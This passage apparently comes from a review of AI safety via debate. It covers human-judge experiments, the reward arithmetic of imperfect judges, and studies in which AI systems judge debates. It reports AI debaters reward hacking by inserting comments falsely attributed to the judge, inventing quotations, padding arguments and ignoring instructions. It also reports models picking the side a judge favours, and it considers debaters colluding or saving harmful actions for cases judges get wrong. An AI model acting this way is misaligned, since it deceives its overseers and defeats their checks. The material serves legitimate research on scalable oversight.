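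In a smaller version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. An estimator who denies that most of the studies support the drug has to expect at least two of the eight to be wrong. The estimator must therefore doubt each of the eight by at least 25 percentage points on average, which gives the prover a much larger error to expose.

The guarantee for honest provers also requires them to know the answer to every smaller claim they might have to defend. Each round must contain few claims, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with their number. The person who judges the final claim must be right, so the method doesn't remove systematic judge error. Developers have to train the estimator more often than the prover, so that it can respond to what the prover has learned.

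The method rejects true arguments that aren't stable. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it could exclude many mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check those parts. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The paper contains no experiments with people or AI systems, so it doesn't show how many real arguments would be stable enough.

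### Rhetorical devices

Both cross-examination and prover-estimator debate rely on a judge who can decide a narrow question correctly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether a debater can influence judges by changing how it argues while both sides work from the same story.

They used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could not invent facts, and the judges saw only the debate, not the story. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices:

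- anchoring, which means building the later speeches around facts from the opening
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- legal or technical jargon
- extra length, including one additional supporting reason

The experiment used 68 debates, 4 unaltered and 64 rewritten. Each of the 369 judges read one and earned a small bonus for choosing the real culprit. The table shows how many percentage points each device moved verdicts towards the side using it.

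| Device | Shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the four devices is statistically significant, but none is significant alone. Each was tested on only about 75 judges, so the experiment can't show which devices work.

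The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when using a device and 50% when the second speaker used one. The overall shift of 8.6 points is half of that gap. But the first speaker won 71% of verdicts in the unaltered debates, so the devices seem to have helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all, although only 72 people judged unaltered debates.

Liu and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six AI models. They showed people only the debates in which the device changed at least one model's verdict in favour of the side using it and changed none the other way. The result therefore probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever worked on its judges, so the screening makes the experiment a better test of the danger from such training.

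Judges were right only about 52% of the time, and the devices barely changed that rate. Liu and colleagues gave the devices to the honest side as often as to the dishonest side, so the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. A supervisor can't expect this if dishonest debaters learn to use the devices more than honest ones do. But these judges apparently could not tell from the evidence who was guilty, which may have made them easier to sway. Judges who can check a decisive quotation might pay less attention to style.

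### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the gap was larger, at 75% to 32%. If speaking first caused these differences, it mattered more than any of the devices.

But the honest side always went first in two of the stories and always went second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. An experimenter would have to run every story in both orders to separate these explanations. Speaking order had a much smaller effect among the university debaters described earlier, whose judges heard longer debates and then conferred. Until there is better evidence, a supervisor could run each important debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treat a changed verdict as a warning.

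### Noticing the device

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. About 30% of those who read rewritten debates named the side using the device. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have helped them resist it, but some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

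Being familiar with a device did not protect people from it. Noticing one may have helped judges resist it, but it didn't help them identify the dishonest side. Judges who correctly named the side using the device were right about the debate 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. Distrusting a device leads to the truth only if the dishonest side is more likely to use it. Judges were also poor at detecting bias in general. Of those who read unaltered debates, 49% reported some bias, compared with 55% of those who read rewritten ones.

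Judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. But almost all of the explanations based on physical evidence came from the two easier stories, and in one of those, judges who cited it did slightly worse than the others. Liu and colleagues also propose checklists and explicit criteria, which they did not test.

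### Trust in the AI's own answer

The judges in the detective experiment had no reason beforehand to think one side was more likely to be right. But a supervisor often knows an AI system's answer, and may trust it because the system is usually correct. When the system is wrong, the side defending its answer starts with an advantage.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of trust without a debate. The researchers gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got advice from GPT-4 on what to look up.

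GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the advice were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research.

People became more confident in the wrong answers after doing research, though the increase was smaller than for the right ones. Research that exposed errors should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers on average. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on these questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

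Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The difficulty of the subjects probably contributed too. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and the truth may have been hard for a non-expert to find in 20 minutes.

An opponent might supply the missing evidence. Recchia and colleagues partly tested this in an earlier experiment with 192 people, who could question a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Those who also read one AI-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model and 75% for the model alone. The arguments gave no clear benefit, but neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full debate.

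### A team that beats its members

Recchia and colleagues also questioned an earlier encouraging result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This looked like evidence that ordinary people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

A person and a model can also outscore the model alone without anybody catching a mistake through questioning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right on both those 30 and the other 70. The person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the rest. Together they get 79 right (30 plus 49), more than the model's 70, although the person has learned nothing from talking to it. If the model later gets all of those 30 right too, the advantage disappears.

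The transcripts partly support this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that people deferred to the model. The pattern also didn't appear on a second test, where participants could rarely have known the answers themselves because the questions were about long stories they had no time to read.

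Researchers studying debate can avoid the same mistake by reporting how well a judge would do by always accepting the AI's preferred answer. They can't make this comparison in consultancy studies that assign the AI an answer.

### Remedies tested on people

Few of the proposed remedies for these problems have had a proper test in the studies that describe them.

| Problem | Remedy | What the study did with people |
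|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Rounds on one narrow claim | Barnes and colleagues used it in debates, without measuring its effect |
| Shifting meanings | Cross-examination of an earlier copy | Barnes and colleagues tried a substitute that relied on good faith |
| Obfuscated arguments | Prover-estimator debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a proof and no experiment |
| Rhetorical devices | Checklists and explicit criteria | Liu and colleagues proposed them only |
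| Trust in the AI's answer | AI advice on what to research | Recchia and colleagues tested it and found no benefit |
| Trust in the AI's answer | One argument for each answer | Recchia and colleagues tested it and found no clear benefit |

A fair test of a remedy would also have to measure how often it makes the honest side lose. For example, an honest debater may need technical terms to explain a technical subject, and a judge trained to distrust jargon could penalize the debater for using them.

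## What the human evidence implies for supervising AI by debate

Even in experiments where debate helped human judges, their final accuracy was sometimes as low as 58%, which is poor for a supervisor who relies on a single verdict. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training AI systems, and training uses verdicts from a very large number of debates. A small advantage for the truth may then be enough, depending on what kind of mistakes the judges make.

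### What a small advantage is worth in training

Suppose the winner of each debate gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1. If the honest side wins with probability p, its average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. At that rate, the honest side would average about +0.15 per debate and the dishonest side about −0.15.

If debaters may choose their answers, this makes honesty the better strategy by 0.15, whether the opponent is honest or lying. Two equally good debaters who give the same answer each win half the time, so each averages 0. Against an honest opponent, a debater therefore averages 0 for telling the truth and −0.15 for lying. Against a liar, it averages +0.15 for telling the truth and 0 for lying.

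A few debates would not reveal such a small advantage, since the honest side would still lose 42 in 100. But it would win more than half the debates in about 92% of 100-debate series, and in almost every series of 1,000. As long as the judges' errors are random, a smaller advantage mainly makes training take longer.

Whether the advantage exists at all matters more. The 57.6% figure has a confidence interval of 47% to 67%, which corresponds to average rewards between −0.06 and +0.34. At the bottom of that range, the same training would slowly teach debaters to lie.

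A similar threshold exists in training where a program checks the answers, for instance by running tests on code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In its model, wrong answers die out during training if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and multiply if it accepts a smaller share. For a debate judge who is right with probability p whichever answer is true, the first share minus the second is again 2p − 1. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic about errors in the reward, and points out that in practice they are often systematic.

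### Mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's error random if it depends on nothing about the question or the response except whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only ones a system in training can learn to trigger. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for debate judges. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

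In an invented example, the honest side wins 65% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the remaining fifth, most judges share a misconception and the honest side wins only 30% of the time. The average is 58%, almost the same as Carro and colleagues' figure. The table shows what happens when a supervisor adds judges, if each judge decides independently and the majority wins.

| | One judge | 11 judges | Very large panel |
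|---|---|---|---|
| Honest win rate on four-fifths of questions | 65% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| Honest win rate on the remaining fifth | 30% | 8% | nearly 0% |
| Overall honest win rate | 58% | 70% | nearly 80% |
| Average reward for lying on the remaining fifth | +0.40 | +0.84 | nearly +1 |

Adding judges raises the honest side's overall win rate, though never above 80%. It also makes lying more likely to succeed on the questions that judges get wrong, because a larger panel makes the same mistake more consistently.

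A debater that can't tell which questions those are does best by always telling the truth. With one judge and an opponent who always takes the other side, its average reward is 0.16 per debate. A debater that recognises the remaining fifth of questions and lies only on those averages 0.32. It would win more debates than an honest system, and the supervisor would see the reward rise while a fifth of the answers were false.

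The debater can gain from lying even if it recognises these questions imperfectly. Lying is the better strategy on any group of questions where the honest side wins less than half the time. In this example, that means any group in which more than about 43% of the questions are ones that judges usually get wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a real case of a reward that was sound on average but not in every case. Models were trained on programming tasks with tests that let some faulty programs pass. Training did not make these programs more common in any of the three model families, as theory predicts when tests still separate right from wrong on average. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

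The human experiments don't show how judges' errors are distributed across questions. Carro and colleagues had 324 debate judges for about 100 questions, or roughly three per question. An experimenter would need dozens of judges on the same question to tell whether the honest debater wins 30% or 65% of the time.

Some findings are worrying, though. Carro and colleagues' judges with a false general belief were right less than half the time even after the debate, so a question on which most judges hold such a belief could easily belong to the bad fifth. A system could also learn to use the rhetorical devices that moved verdicts by about 9 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' study. Carro and colleagues also point out that their debaters argued for assigned statements. Their results therefore describe average performance, and a debater free to search for the falsehoods that judges are most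 likely to believe might do better.

### Replacing human debaters with AI systems

AI debaters differ from human ones in ways that could help or hurt the honest side. A supervisor can have two copies of the same system debate each other, which should help the honest side because both debaters have equal ability.

Training debaters against the judge could help either the honest or the dishonest side. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as human debaters did, relative to the length of its speeches. Training might help the honest side by correcting this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* proposes watching whether the judge becomes more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Accuracy did rise in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges could rely on verified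 quotations. But on questions where judges make systematic errors, more training should help the dishonest side.

The honest side will probably do worse on harder questions. In Boudreau and McCubbins's study, listeners earned much less from an exchange of reasons on hard maths problems than on easy ones, and supervisors would use debate for questions harder than either.

If training in truthfulness makes current AI debaters reluctant to lie or bad at it, today's experiments overestimate how often the true side will win against a system that has learned to argue for anything.

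Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently after rewording. The models then debated each other, with another AI model as judge. They were more persuasive when defending positions they had already chosen, although a second AI model rated their arguments more highly when they argued against those positions.

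The researchers see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the questions had no known answers, so the model had the advantage when it argued for what it believed. A model with a false belief would presumably have the same advantage when defending it. As AI systems come to know more than people, their beliefs should be true more often, but a supervisor would be relying on debate partly to find the false ones.

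Another result from the same experiment is more worrying for debates in which systems choose their answers. The researchers described to each model a judge whose values conflicted with its own, then asked it to choose a side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution was given a vindictive judge. The models tended to pick the side that the judge would favour. If AI systems in training do this too, they will give false answers on the questions where judges already hold a strong false belief.

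### When a critic helps an AI judge

People can't judge every debate in a long training run. Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). They expect developers to use existing AI systems as judges when training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

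Early results with AI judges were mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 study covered mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly. In those cases, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

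In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weak judge. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered false, so this was a fairer comparison than consultancy with assigned answers.

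The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
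| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the objection without checking it. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong solution is the more important error in training, because it rewards bad work.

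Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each outcome. One program had to decide whether a certain total was possible for a branching diagram with n points. It ruled out only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest total with three points is 5, so the program was wrong to allow 3, the judge checked this case and rejected the program.

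In the other example, a program gave the wrong result for an input of 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and then dismissed the correct objection with high confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the gains fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. But the failures resemble those of the jurors who heard an opposing expert explain a flaw and still could not tell good research from bad. When the judge is a person, a very capable AI system would probably meet the first condition, because it would find errors better than the person would. The second condition depends on whether the person can and will check what the system finds.

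Further rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with a judge who read the full debate. A single good objection seems to provide most of the benefit of debate if the judge can check it, at least when nobody has trained the debaters to win.

### Training with an opponent

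Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), the paper described in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, did train the debaters. One AI model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition-style maths problem, Bob argued that her solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues took eight verdicts each time, and if six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

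For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, so that the judge saw only her solution. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell. For instance, she learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Developers call this kind of exploit reward hacking. The eight verdicts did not prevent it, because they came from the same model and shared its systematic errors.

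With Bob in the game, the judge remained a fairly good guide to correctness for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than raising it, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

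This is the best evidence so far that debate can reduce the exploitation of systematic errors during training. But truthful argument did not win on its own. Without a word limit, Bob learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. The limit also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

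Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer and discard his arguments after training, since only Alice's first answer will be used. The judge can therefore make many mistakes in Bob's favour, provided that Bob does better against wrong solutions than against right ones. For example, if Bob talked the judge out of 40% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, Alice's score would still average 0.6 for a right solution and 0.3 for a wrong one. But Bob has to do better against wrong solutions on every kind of question, or Alice will learn to give wrong answers on the kinds where he doesn't.

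Several further experiments bear on the differences between human and AI debaters:

- Instructions to be honest or dishonest had little lasting effect. Bob's usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway. When the instructions told Alice to give wrong answers, training taught her to ignore them, and her accuracy reached about the same peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to overcome than a goal the system has learned.
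- With a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although replies had shown no benefit with the stronger judge.
- When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. Bob could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions, so the difficulty seems to have been in persuading the judge.

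The results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, where a plausible falsehood may be harder to expose. The judge was also similar to the debaters, whereas a person supervising a far more capable system would be unlike the system. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two systems that already shared a harmful goal could cooperate to deceive the judge.

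Using several AI judges will not necessarily remove their shared errors. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false general beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels of different models with different invented backgrounds, the figures were 11% and 28%. Mixed panels may therefore be safer, though the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference.

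### Human judgement as the bottleneck

Even if AI systems judge most debates, someone has to decide whether those judges can be trusted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, regards human judgement as a central obstacle to making AI systems behave as people want. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of training and supervision, but that researchers have studied their weaknesses too little. They name five bottlenecks:

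- biased judgement that changes with the context
- values that differ between people
- limited attention and time
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify an answer

Debate mainly addresses the last of these by having an expert opponent direct the judge to a smaller question. It may demand more of the others. For instance, judges have to interpret a debater's silence, which laboratory participants often did badly.

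Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Institute, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. In their plan, an AI model imitates human judges, so the developer would need evidence that the human judges make few systematic errors and that the model imitates them accurately. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to achieve. Trial debates in subjects such as mathematics could measure human error, but judges might do worse in subjects where nobody can check their decisions. It is also unclear how many systematic errors would be acceptable.

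They limit the plan to work where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Even there, they assume the worst about those mistakes, because a system with harmful goals could save its harmful actions for the cases that judges get wrong. In the invented example, judges get a fifth of all questions wrong.

Judges may also need to combine evidence that is less independent than it looks, a problem for which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate has no good solution. Suppose two safety tests each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but that could rise to 10% if they fail for the same reason. Two debaters could report both results accurately and still leave the judge far too confident, unless one of them knew about the shared weakness and could explain it.

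AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, recommends more experiments with people. It proposes giving more weight to confident judges, letting judges confer, and varying how long they have to think. It also proposes testing cross-examination and prover-estimator debate with human participants, and checking whether small changes in what judges see can reverse a debate's outcome.
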